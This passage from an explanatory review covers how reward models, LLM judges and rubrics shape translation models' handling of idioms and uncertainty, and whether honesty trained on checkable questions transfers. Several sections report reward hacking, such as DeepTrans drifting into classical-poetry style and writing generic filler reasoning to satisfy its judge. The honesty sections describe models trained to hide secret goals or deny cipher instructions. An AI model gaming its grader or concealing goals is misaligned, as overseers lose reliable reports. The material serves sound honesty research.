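The models also improved by 8.4 points on average at translating ordinary sentences, although they had trained only on idioms. Training the models to directly imitate the reference translations made them about 5.6 points worse at idioms than before.

The size of the gains is uncertain because two of the five measures in the average are the reward models' own scores. Training against a score tends to raise it whether or not the translations improve. The other three measures compare each translation with a reference, but the average doesn't show how much of the gains came from them.

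The similar results for all four rewards are also odd. The penalty for literal translations takes no account of the source idiom. A model could avoid the penalty for "to put down a rabbit" by writing "to play a trick on someone" or any other phrase that doesn't mention a rabbit. Yet this reward worked as well as one that compares the translation with the idiom. Models trained only on Chinese idioms also did slightly better on Hindi idioms than models trained on Hindi ones. Since Chinese idioms can't teach a model what a Hindi idiom means, the training probably taught a general habit, such as giving the meaning of a phrase in short, natural English, which let the models use knowledge they already had.

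That would mean the scores added little information about individual idioms. It would also be encouraging for the overseer. Christiano asked how to get a model to try its best to explain what it understands, and this training seems to have done some of that for translation. Agarwal and colleagues didn't compare the results with training on random rewards, which would have helped to show how much the scores mattered. They point out that a model trained this way can only become as good as the quality estimation model that grades it.

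### Language models as judges

Quality estimation models are less reliable for literature, where a good translation may differ greatly from the original wording. Wang, Meng and Zhou (2025), in *Deep Reasoning Translation via Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used a large language model, DeepSeek-v3, as the judge. Their system, DeepTrans, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that translates literary English into Chinese. They trained it on source sentences alone, most of which contained metaphors or similes.

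DeepTrans first writes out its reasoning and then gives a translation. The judge scores the translation from 0 to 100 and the reasoning as 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is

reward = translation score + 20 × reasoning score

The reasoning gets the full 2 only if it discusses several possible translations in detail and weighs them against each other. After training, the average score GPT-4o gave the translations on the same 100-point scale rose from 66.2 to 75.4. The CometKiwi score, which was not used in training, rose only from 70.4 to 71.8.

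Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, trained a Qwen model to decide for each sentence whether to translate it directly or first search a collection of idiom explanations. The quality part of the reward averages two scores. One comes from COMET, a relative of CometKiwi that also reads a reference translation. The other comes from a language model that applies a five-point rubric, a written list of what an answer must do to earn each grade. The table shortens the criteria and uses invented translations of *il a posé un lapin à Claire*.

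| Points | Criterion | Possible translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores or mistranslates the idiom, or gives only its literal meaning | "He put a rabbit down on Claire." |
| 2 | Attempts the figurative meaning but gets it largely wrong | "He played a trick on Claire." |
| 3 | Gives the basic meaning, with small inaccuracies or awkward wording | "He was absent to Claire's meeting." |
| 4 | Accurate and fluent, with slight flaws in nuance | "He didn't turn up to meet Claire." |
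| 5 | Accurate, natural and idiomatic | "He stood Claire up." |

For Chinese-to-English idioms, reinforcement learning raised the average rubric score from 0.64 to 0.73 out of 1. The trained model searched for help with 31% of the Chinese sentences and 77% of the English ones, and did better than versions that always or never searched. Twenty native Chinese speakers also preferred its output in a blind comparison, though they rated only 32 examples.

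Deciding to search is a practical response to uncertainty, since a model gains little from looking up an idiom it already knows. But the reader sees only the final translation, not whether the model needed to search or how well the result fitted. When Li and colleagues made the system search every time, it looked up the Chinese for "adsorbed water" and found an unrelated idiom about attaching oneself to powerful people. The translation then described water "attaching itself" to biological materials and gave no sign of the error.

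### What these rewards do to a doubtful answer

In early experiments, DeepTrans sometimes added an explanation to its translation. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-v3 sort outputs into three groups: a translation alone, a translation with an explanation, or an explanation alone. Outputs in the last two groups received a total reward of zero, however good the translation and reasoning were.

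Suppose a model trained this way gives eight translations of the rabbit sentence. All eight correctly say that he stood Claire up, which would earn each a reward of 120, but one adds a note saying "This is an idiom, and I am not certain of the meaning" and earns 0 instead. The mean reward is now 105 and the standard deviation about 40, so the seven plain answers each have an advantage of about +0.4 and the one with the note has −2.6. Even a bad literal translation with 10 points for quality and full marks for reasoning would earn 50, more than the correct translation with the note.

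The check makes sense for someone who wants to read a novel without interruptions, but it rules out the kind of answer Christiano was hoping for. DeepTrans can earn up to 40 points for considering several meanings in its reasoning, but its answer can include only one. An overseer could find the alternatives by reading the reasoning, but the judge checks only that the reasoning is detailed, so a model could also earn these points by inventing alternatives it never took seriously.

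None of the levels in the five-point rubric gives credit for hedges, though the rubric doesn't forbid them. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the French sentence meaning "He stood Claire up" and 40% to "He played a trick on Claire". If it gives only the first meaning, it gets 5 points when right and 2 when wrong, an average of 3.8. If it gives both and says which is more likely, the judge might well rate the answer as conveying the basic meaning awkwardly and award 3, in which case the model would score higher on average by not expressing its uncertainty.

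Li and colleagues also evaluated translations with a scheme that deducts points for each error. It counts additions, meaning content that is not in the source, as accuracy errors. A judge who applied this strictly would deduct points for "possibly", because the French sentence contains no such word.

### Preferences for confident wording

Reward models trained on human preferences can penalize hedges even without an explicit rule against hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the overconfidence of language models to the human judgments used in their training, because the people comparing answers tended to reject those that expressed uncertainty. Leng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. One of their remedies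 was to include stated confidence in the reward model's training data so that it could learn when high confidence was justified.

Language models used as judges have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025) found that judges, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to answers that expressed certainty or doubt, and penalized doubt more heavily. If a judge takes off half a point for "possibly", whether the answer is well founded or a guess, training will remove the word from both kinds of answer.

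Unbiased comparisons can also teach the wrong probabilities. Most preference training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that using a model's own probabilities as the Bradley-Terry strengths can distort them. Suppose a Klingon word refers to a small animal in half of all passages and a large one in the other half, but never to a medium-sized one. A truthful judge looks at two descriptions and picks the one closer to the animal in the passage. "Medium-sized" beats "small" whenever the animal is large, which is half the time, and beats "large" whenever it is small. Each description therefore wins half of its comparisons against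 each of the others. The best fit gives all three the same probability, so the model learns to assign one third to "medium-sized", which is never correct.

Shi and colleagues tested this with a language model that predicted what would happen when a simulated robot pushed a cube. The model was accurate at first, but after training on a truthful judge's comparisons, it gave 33–43% of its probability to outcomes that never happened in the simulations of that situation. A different training formula, which accounted for how the judge chose winners, kept this figure at or below 1.4% using the same comparisons. The mathematical cause of the problem is that an answer can win a comparison by being closer to the truth than one particular rival, even if it is unlikely to be true. The experiment covered one simulated task rather than translation, but the same cause would also apply to descriptions of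 a word.

### What happens when a model trains against its judge for too long

Any automatic judge gives some bad answers high scores, and reinforcement learning tends to make those answers more common. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He et al., 2024) reports this problem with quality estimation models. As training went on, the reward kept rising while the translations got worse, because the quality estimation model gave high scores to some incorrect translations. The researchers reduced the problem by using simple rules to detect and penalize such errors. These rules can catch obvious failures, such as output in the wrong language, but they would be much less likely to catch an error like "to play a trick on someone", which is fluent English of about the right length.

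Halfway through training, DeepTrans began to translate everything into the style of classical Chinese poetry, which its judge, DeepSeek-v3, evidently scored highly. The CometKiwi score for one test sentence, from an O. Henry story, fell from 82 to 58 as the style changed, then recovered to 77 by the end of training. Wang and colleagues regard the preference for classical style as a bias of the judge, because modern readers would find it harder to follow.

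Whether the model recovered depended on how finely the judge scored the translations. With a 100-point or five-point scale, the model eventually stopped using the classical style. With a three-point scale, the style became stronger. O. Henry's sentence "One evening she came home elated" became verse in which the woman walks with light steps and her smile is like a flower against the sunset, though the original mentions neither a flower nor a sunset. Wang and colleagues suggest that small improvements don't change a score on such a coarse scale, so the model gets no signal to return to plainer language.

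A second judge may not detect this kind of drift. While DeepTrans was producing classical Chinese, GPT-4o still rated its translations higher than those from the start of training. CometKiwi's score fell, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't interpret the style. Two language models trained on much of the same text may share the same preferences, just as models in a peer prediction pool may share the same mistakes.

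Judges can also give the same translations different scores even when they agree on which are better. Li and colleagues had three language models apply the five-point rubric to the same English-to-Chinese idiom translations. All three models ranked the researchers' system first, but its average score was 0.86 from Claude Opus 4.8, 0.79 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.59 from DeepSeek 3.2. Reinforcement learning can work with any of these judges because it compares answers within a group, but a developer can't simply treat such a score as the probability that an answer is right.

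### A judge that gives calibrated probabilities

One remedy is to calibrate the judge's probabilities. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a judge with about 26 billion parameters reads a problem and a solution and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the correct answer or writing any text. Language models tend to favor an option for its position, so the method asks the question twice, swapping the order of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and averages the results. It then adjusts the average probability p by Platt scaling, as in the entropy method, but with ln(p / (1 − p)) in place of the entropy.

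The best-fitting values, A = 1.04 and B = −0.56, turn a raw probability of 80% into 71%. About 100 labelled answers were enough to fit the two numbers well on fixed sets of test questions, but the researchers used 1,024 for the training reward.

They used different rewards to train a small Qwen model (1.7 billion parameters) on mathematics problems. The table shows its accuracy on 500 new problems.

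| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, built on the same underlying model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 76.9% |

Rewards from the calibrated judge trained the model as well as rewards based on the correct answers, and the result for random rewards rules out the possibility that any training would have had this effect. The calibrated judge's lead over the ordinary judge was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in calibration was clearer. On the answers that the small model produced during training, the calibrated judge had an average error of 0.07 and the ordinary judge 0.14, although both had gone through the same fitting procedure. If the model had been learning to exploit the judge, the gap between the judge's probabilities and the true accuracy would have grown, but it didn't grow over the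 100 training steps.

The judge did worse on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the small model usually got wrong, the judge gave the model's answers an average probability of 28%, but only 17% were right. The judge was also overconfident about code. Of the answers it rated above 90% before the adjustment, only 74% were correct. Refitting the adjustment on 100 labelled programs cut the average calibration error for code from 0.14 to 0.09. All the training results come from single runs on mathematics, with a judge from the researchers' own company. That judge was about 15 times as large as the model being trained, whereas a model that explains idioms may be more accurate about them than its judge.

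For French idioms, a bilingual speaker could label 100 explanations and the developer could fit the judge to those labels, but this wouldn't teach the judge any French. Suppose 60% of a model's explanations are right and the judge can't tell which. After fitting, it would give every explanation a probability of 60%. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that such a judge has a calibration error of zero. It is useless for training, though, because it gives every answer the same reward. It is still better than an uncalibrated judge that confidently rates the conjuror explanation higher, which would teach the model that mistake.

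A developer could also use the judge's probability to train stated confidence. If that probability replaces the correctness label in the RLCR reward, the model maximizes its reward by stating the judge's probability. If the judge is well calibrated on these answers, the model's confidence will be too, but it will reflect the judge's evidence rather than the model's own. A model with strong evidence for the answer "to stand someone up" would learn to state 60% confidence if the judge could only give that answer a 60% probability.

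### A rubric that gives credit for hedging

A more direct remedy is to write a rubric that pays for hedges. Suppose a developer grades explanations of *poser un lapin* as follows and has a judge who knows the right meaning:

| Explanation | Stated plainly | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 |

If a judge gives 5 points to a right answer whether or not it is hedged, 3 to a hedged wrong answer and 1 to a plain wrong answer, training would teach the model to put "possibly" in front of everything. The scoring seems fair, because a warning makes a wrong answer less harmful and a model shouldn't lose points for being modest about a right one. But if the model has a chance p of being right, a plain answer averages 1 + 4p points and a hedged one 3 + 2p, so the hedged answer scores higher unless p is exactly 1. Even a model that is 95% sure would average 4.9 with a hedge and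 4.8 without. If it hedged everything, readers could no longer tell its firm knowledge from its guesses.

To prevent this, the rubric has to charge something for an unnecessary hedge. Let u be the number of points that a hedge costs when the answer is right, and v the number it saves when the answer is wrong. The model gains by hedging only if

p < v / (u + v)

In the table, u is 0 and v is 2, so the threshold is 1 and hedging never lowers the score. If a right but hedged answer earns 4 points instead of 5, the threshold falls to two-thirds. The model would then state "to stand someone up" plainly when it is 95% sure and hedge when it is 50% sure. A single threshold gives only two levels of confidence, as with LACIE. A rubric with more levels would need a separate penalty for each, so it would be simpler to ask the model for a numerical confidence and use a proper scoring rule.

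A model could also exploit the corrected rubric by listing every meaning it can think of: "It may mean to stand someone up, to play a trick on someone, or to put down a rabbit." A lenient judge would find the right meaning in the list and award 4 points for a right but hedged answer. A plain answer earns more than 4 on average only if the model is at least 75% sure, so the model would give the list whenever it was less sure than that. The developer could instead require a probability for each meaning and score those, as in the methods for ambiguous phrases.

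Both corrections require the judge to identify the right meaning. Otherwise, the threshold applies to the chance that the judge accepts the answer, as with any proxy label. A model that assigns an 80% probability to the judge accepting the conjuror explanation would state it without hedging.

A judge without the right answer could instead reward "appropriate uncertainty" based on the wording alone, but it can only detect whether a hedge is present, not whether the model has reason to doubt its answer. An experiment in DeepTrans shows how a model might respond. Wang and colleagues stopped rewarding detailed reasoning and instead gave zero to any answer with fewer than ten tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. The model learned to write a few sentences about understanding the meaning and making the translation accurate, with nothing specific to the text. Rewarding the presence of a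 hedge would probably teach a model to add one such as "I may be mistaken, as idioms can vary" to every answer.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

All of these rubrics combine the quality of the answer and the honesty of the hedge in one score, so a model can trade one for the other. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (OpenAI, 2025) rewards them separately. The model, a version of GPT-5, first answers as usual. It is then asked for a "confession" that reports whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge rewards the confession only for its honesty, and this reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that took a shortcut loses no reward by admitting it. In the experiments, the model often confessed when its answer had been misleading or had left out its shortcomings, and training made the confessions somewhat more honest.

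A translator could work the same way. It would translate the sentence as "He stood Claire up" and get its full score from DeepTrans's judge or the five-point rubric. Asked afterwards how it chose this wording, it might report, "I was choosing between 'stood up' and 'played a trick on'. I chose the first because the text mentions a restaurant, but I am only about 70% sure." Because the report is separate from the translation, the format check wouldn't reduce the reward to zero, and a judge that penalizes hedges wouldn't receive it. Readers who only want the story can ignore the report, and the overseer can use it to decide which sentences to show to a French speaker.

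The judge still needs a way to tell whether the report is honest. For a broken instruction, it can often compare the report with what the model did. For doubt about an idiom, it could compare the report with the model's reasoning, which an English-only overseer can read if the model reasons in English. A report that no other meaning seemed possible would be suspect if the reasoning covered the conjuror explanation at length. But if the developer punishes every mismatch during training, the model can also avoid mismatches by leaving its doubts out of the reasoning. The developer would therefore have to keep the reward for the report from changing the reasoning.

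The judge could also compare the stated 70% with how often the model repeats its translation when asked again. If the developer trained only the confidence report, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, training would not reward the model for making its translations more repetitive to seem sure. But a model that gave the conjuror meaning every time could still honestly report complete confidence.

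## Whether honesty learned on checkable questions carries over

Most of the rewards described so far are meant to grade answers that the overseer can't check. A developer could instead train a model only on questions that have reference answers and hope that it answers the rest just as honestly. In 2021 Christiano proposed an experiment to test this, using a language that many people speak so that researchers can check the outcome.

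The model has learned to predict English and French text, with few translations between them. The researchers act as if they know only the French they can look up in a grammar book and a dictionary. They train the model to answer questions about grammar and about the literal meanings of words, but not about tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. Bilingual speakers grade its answers about tone, but only at the end.

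For the French sentence *il m'a posé un lapin* ("he stood me up"), the researchers could ask the model during training why *m'* comes before the verb, or what *lapin* means. In the final test, they would ask whether the speaker is annoyed.

Annoyed and amused speakers go on to say different things, so a model that predicts French well must already make some use of tone. If it describes tone badly, it probably has not learned to report the information it uses. Most tests of generalization can't distinguish a failure to report information from a lack of it. Tone might also be harder to describe than grammar, so Christiano suggested testing every model on the same category, such as grammar, and comparing models trained on that category with models that were not.

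The researchers could also divide the questions by language, training on German and Spanish and testing on French, or by reading level, training on school-level sentences and testing on college-level ones. Christiano wanted only three to five categories because he thought the real problem has only a few steps, from questions people answer quickly, to ones they answer after careful thought, to ones where careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, to ones people never get right.

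### Plausible answers and true ones

Christiano guessed that training on grammar and word meanings alone would fail. Asked about tone, the model might reply that *en colère* means "angry", which is true but doesn't answer the question. An overseer who knows no French can still notice this and reward only answers about tone. The overseer can also check for coherence, for example by comparing the claimed tone with the sentence's literal meaning or asking about the same construction in several contexts. These checks rely on a person's sense of what fits together, unlike the coherence rewards that a model computes from its own probabilities.

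| | Grammar | Word meanings | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses it to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Model gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Unknown |

A model could pass all the checks either by reporting what it has learned about tone or by inventing convincing answers. "The speaker is annoyed" and "the speaker is pleased, because a rabbit is a nice present" both sound like answers about tone. The second fails the coherence check if the next sentence means "I waited for an hour", but a model that was better at inventing answers would have taken that sentence into account. Christiano hoped that for a model forced to answer truthfully about grammar and words, answering truthfully about tone would also be easiest.

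One commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%. They expected the model to get some questions about tone right, which would impress many people, but to give plausible wrong answers more often than if it had trained on tone directly. They thought it would be irresponsible to use such a model for important decisions. Training for plausibility could then hide the problem by making the answers much more plausible but only somewhat more accurate.

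Christiano replied that every stricter check rules out more ways of answering badly. He argued that a model has to understand what people mean by the words it uses to stay coherent under any questioning, and that by then the truth may be the easiest thing left to learn. The commenter doubted that the checks leave so few options, arguing that a model that is coherent but often wrong fits the training as well as a completely honest one, and so does a model at any level of accuracy in between. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%, which he described as not too likely.

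Some evidence supports the commenter's warning. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more accurate. But that training didn't include Christiano's repeated checks for coherence, so the finding doesn't settle the argument.

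Christiano's biggest worry about his own design was that the model's original training text contains a lot of honest talk about French and very little convincing nonsense about it. A model might therefore learn to be honest about French for a reason that would not apply to subjects nobody understands. He suggested a harder version in which a model plays StarCraft, a strategy video game, and explains its play in English without ever having read about the game.

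### From one kind of question to another

No published study appears to have run the tone experiment itself. Among the experiments that come close, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, made the clearest attempt to separate failing to report from not knowing. They studied reward models that read an instruction and two responses and pick the response that follows the instruction better. They trained these models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, for 69 such pairs. Their main measure is

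elicitation = accuracy after training on other questions / accuracy after training on the tested kind

The denominator estimates what the model is capable of. A second measure, differential elicitation, subtracts from the numerator the accuracy of picking whichever response the original model finds more probable. In an invented example, a model trained on grammar and word meanings picks the better of two descriptions of tone 66% of the time, and a model trained on tone does so 88% of the time. Picking the description the original model finds more probable is right 55% of the time. Elicitation is 66/88 = 0.75, but differential elicitation is (66 − 55)/88 = 0.125, so training on grammar and word meanings added little.

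A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on instructions for writing Python code was 84% accurate on questions about US history, where guessing would give 50%. But Clymer and colleagues call such results misleading. When an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for a wrong answer, the models often picked the wrong answer. They seemed to have learned to favor text that sounded like a typical person on the internet, which is usually also the better response. Methods that used the models' internal representations did better than ordinary training, but were still near or below chance on 6 of the 15 hardest pairs.

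This is a concrete form of Christiano's worry. Online explanations of French idioms are mostly right, so a model that imitates them would do well on *poser un lapin* without having learned to report its own knowledge. It could not do the same with whale calls, because nobody has written reliable explanations of them to imitate.

Moving from easy questions to hard ones also gives mixed results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy questions often worked about as well on hard ones as training on hard questions did. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this in finer steps. They took the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and fitted the formula

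probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

which gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance on one that is a unit easier. They sorted each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer was best between neighboring levels and shrank as the gap grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

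These tests don't separate honest reporting from ability, since a model may be unable to solve the harder problems. They also show that an overseer can't easily tell which questions are easy for a model. On most of the datasets, school grade, question length and similar human measures had little or no relation to difficulty for models. An English speaker might choose *poser un lapin* as an easy French example because it is short and uses common words, but it is an idiom meaning "to stand someone up", which a reader can't work out from the words alone.

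### Adding coherence to supervised training

Canavan and colleagues tested a method closer to Christiano's combination of known answers and coherence checks. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that score a statement as true or false based on a model's internal activity. They trained one probe with labels on the easy task of judging whether one number is larger than another, a second without labels to give opposite scores to contradictory statements, and a third on both objectives.

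The probe trained on the easy task of comparing numbers sometimes worked on surprisingly different tasks. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87, but it reached only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

The methods often picked up other features of a statement instead of its truth. When a prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. On statements by politicians and others, nearly all of them tracked political leaning more closely than truth, even when the prompt asked about truth. For idioms, they might pick up how natural an explanation sounds in English. The combined probe sometimes did better than the rest, but not reliably. Its coherence check only compared a statement with its opposite, which made it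 much cruder than the ones Christiano had in mind. Coherence can achieve more in other settings. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* beat human labels at guessing an author's gender from a writing sample, a task at which models far outperform people.

In the test most relevant to uncertainty, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from the mathematics. For every method that lacked labels for the task, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation, and the scores were about as confident for the opinions as for the solutions. Such methods could also give confident scores to readings of a phrase whose meaning the context leaves open.

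### Getting models to reveal what they hide

Honesty elicitation tries to make a model say what it knows when it otherwise would not. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared methods in five settings where a model makes statements it appears to believe are false. They allowed no training that required understanding the test questions. Their most effective training data showed a model that had been instructed to deceive users and admitted this when asked. Training on this data raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty increased it to 65%. Training on unrelated data such as code helped much less.

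One setting closely resembles the case of a language that the overseer can't read. The researchers taught a Claude model to obey instructions written in a cipher that shifts each letter by 19 places, and to deny that it had received any. After honesty training that contained nothing about ciphers, the model could correctly report that a string of letters was an instruction to "treat each moment like high drama". With the best method, it answered honestly about 80% of the time.

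This is the most encouraging result for the English-only overseer, but it differs from the idiom case in two ways. This model had learned to deny what it knew, whereas a model that misreports an idiom may never have learned to put that knowledge into words. This model had also presumably read many English explanations of ciphers, so Christiano's worry about the training text applies too.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models that Chinese developers had trained to avoid or misstate facts about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, rather than models made dishonest for an experiment. The researchers asked 90 questions on such topics, ten times each, and counted how many of over 1,500 known facts appeared in the answers. One Qwen model with 8 billion parameters revealed 26% of the facts at first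 and 73% after training on general examples of honesty. Those examples did not cover the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the model.

However, part of the gain had little to do with honesty. Training on ordinary chat questions also made the answers more truthful. Showing the model 16 correct answers to unrelated factual questions was very effective, but any unrelated chat also helped noticeably. Both may work mostly by disrupting the habit of censorship, and a model that doesn't censor its answers about *lapin* has no such habit to disrupt. None of the methods removed all the false statements.

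### Matching the truth or matching the model's belief

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) report unusually wide transfer from simple questions. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as getting a user's email address, and told it not to reveal that goal. The original model always denied having a secret goal, while the trained model almost always admitted it and rarely claimed a goal it didn't have.

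To find out which part of the training mattered, the researchers then chose expert-level questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, which it apparently believed. Training the model to say that this answer was false, in line with the facts, removed most of the transfer. Much of the transfer returned when they instead trained it to say that the answer was true, in line with its apparent belief.

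If a model firmly believes that *poser un lapin* refers to a conjuror's trick, using a dictionary to train it to reject that meaning corrects one answer but also teaches it to say something it doesn't believe. Honesty is more likely to carry over if the developer trains on questions where the model's belief matches the reference answer. A reward based on the Brier score may cause the same problem, because it lowers the model's stated confidence in answers it would give every time. Li and colleagues didn't train on stated probabilities, so it's unknown how much this would weaken the transfer.

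### What this means for a hedge about an idiom

In all of the honesty studies, researchers looked for something the model knew and could have said, but a hedge depends on the model recognizing that it doesn't know. Wang and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. If a model thinks there is a 60% chance that *poser un lapin* means "to stand someone up" and gives that meaning without a hedge, it hasn't lied by this definition, so training against lies gives it no clear reason to add one.

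*Split Personality Training* (2026) suggests this gap is real. The method trains a second, honest persona that comments on the model's answers. Training on some kinds of misbehavior carried over well to others. The one exception was made-up statistics, which the persona was very bad at spotting unless it had been trained on them. The suggested explanation is that telling an invented fact from a remembered one takes a different internal process from noticing bad behavior. An invented meaning for an idiom is much more like an invented statistic than a secret goal.

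The evidence on calibration itself points the same way, since models trained with RLCR were much worse calibrated on unfamiliar datasets than on the one used in training. Those datasets were all in English, so the comparison doesn't show how calibration would change in a new language. Agarwal and colleagues found that training on Chinese idioms helped with Hindi ones, but they measured translation quality, not whether the model was less confident when it was wrong.

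A developer could make honesty more likely to carry over by choosing the checkable questions well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Probes trained on all the kinds together, including sycophancy, did well on every one. Variety in the training questions therefore seems to matter more than their number.

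Single French words would be a poor choice on their own. They teach the model to answer "rabbit" when asked about *lapin*, and this habit could carry over to the idiom. They could also make the model overconfident. As an invented example, a model might be right about 90% of single words, whichever words the developer picks, and learn to say "90% sure" every time. It would be perfectly calibrated in training, but if it still said 90% on idioms and got only half of them right, it would be overconfident by 40 points. Another model might say 90% for the words because it bases its confidence on the evidence for each one, and it would drop to about 50% for idioms. The developer could tell the two models apart only by testing them on idioms.

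Training on German and Spanish idioms from a dictionary would help to separate them if the set included both idioms the model knows well and idioms it can only guess at, because a model that always stated the same confidence would then lose reward. The developer could hold back French, have bilingual speakers grade the model's explanations of French idioms such as *poser un lapin*, and compare its calibration with that of a model trained directly on French idioms. This would be Christiano's experiment with languages in place of grammar and tone, and with the model also stating its confidence in each answer. A good result would justify some trust in the model's hedges about other well-documented languages, but much less in its hedges about Klingon in his thought experiment, where the model has never read an English explanation of anything in the language.

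## Evaluating answers without reference translations

Christiano's experiment ends with bilingual speakers grading the model's answers about French. A full evaluation has to test whether each explanation is right, whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and whether the answer helps the reader. These need separate tests because a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it could answer every question with "It is a French expression", which is correct but doesn't help the reader.

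### Bilingual speakers who took no part in training

The most direct way to test correctness is to have a panel of people who speak both languages judge the explanation against the French passage, which they can do without a reference translation. The developer should not use the panel's verdicts in training, since a model rewarded by them may learn to persuade the panel rather than explain the passage correctly.

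Picking the model version with the highest panel score can make that score too high, even if the panel's verdicts never serve as rewards. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which explains 70% of idioms correctly, and the panel grades 200 answers from each. Chance alone shifts each score by about 3 points, so the best of the 20 will probably score around 76%, though its true accuracy is still 70%. The final figure should therefore come from questions that were not used to choose the version.

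Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, recruited such a panel to grade 900 translations from nine systems. They gave guidelines and a quiz to 20 native Chinese speakers fluent in English and kept the five who scored best. Three people graded each translation. They marked the words that conveyed the idiom, named the type of error, and rated how serious it was and how sure they were. The majority decided, and one of the researchers settled ties. The researchers chose texts published after the systems' release years so that the sentences were less likely to be in the training data. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases.

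The grading categories should not penalize a model for paraphrasing an idiom instead of using an equivalent one. In *It's Not a Walk in the Park!* (2025), a study of idioms in speech translation, annotators marked a translation as correct if it used an idiom or a paraphrase, and put literal translations in a separate category. "He stood Claire up" and "he missed his appointment with Claire without telling her" would both count as correct, but the literal "he put down a rabbit for Claire" would not.

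A panel can make mistakes too. Its members may not know a rare or old idiom, so they should be free to consult a dictionary or say that they don't know. Confident wording may also sway them, as it sways the people who compare answers for preference training, so the developer can remove the stated confidence from each answer before the panel grades it.

### How far automatic scores agree with bilingual speakers

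Panels are slow and expensive, so developers often use automatic metrics instead. Yang and colleagues compared several of these with their panel's ratings. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The last column covers only the words that translate the idiom.

| Metric | Needs a reference translation | Whole translation | Idiom only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | 0.27 | 0.34 |
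| COMET | Yes | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| MetricX-23 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| MetricX-23, reference-free version | No | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| MetricX-24, reference-free version | No | 0.09 | −0.21 |

Even the best metrics agreed only moderately with the panel. Without a reference translation, the scores for the idiom itself were either unrelated to the panel's ratings or tended to fall slightly as the ratings rose. An overseer who picked the translation of *poser un lapin* with the highest reference-free score might do no better than chance.

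Automatic metrics can agree with human ratings much more closely when a reference exists. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.845 between COMET and human ratings of Gemini 3's translations, compared with 0.166 for BLEU. The reference contains the idiom's meaning, so COMET only has to detect the same meaning in different words.

A more recent study suggests why reference-free scores do so badly. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, collected English sentences with idioms and gave each one a literal and an idiomatic translation. For example, "once in a blue moon" became *une fois dans une lune bleue*, which means nothing special in French, or *tous les 36 du mois*, a French idiom for "hardly ever". They scored both versions with 11 quality estimation models and 10 language models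 acting as judges, and calculated

preference ratio = average score of literal translations / average score of idiomatic translations

A ratio above 1 means the scorer gives literal translations higher scores on average than idiomatic ones. For example, if literal translations averaged 80 points and idiomatic ones 64, the ratio would be 1.25.

Most systems, especially older metrics and smaller models, preferred the literal translations. Only the two larger versions of MetricX-24 and one judge, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, consistently preferred the idiomatic ones. Marmonier and colleagues also built three-sentence passages in which none, one, two or all of the idioms had literal translations. Only the large Gemma model reliably ranked these passages correctly, so a metric that distinguishes a very good translation from a very bad one may still fail to detect a partial improvement.

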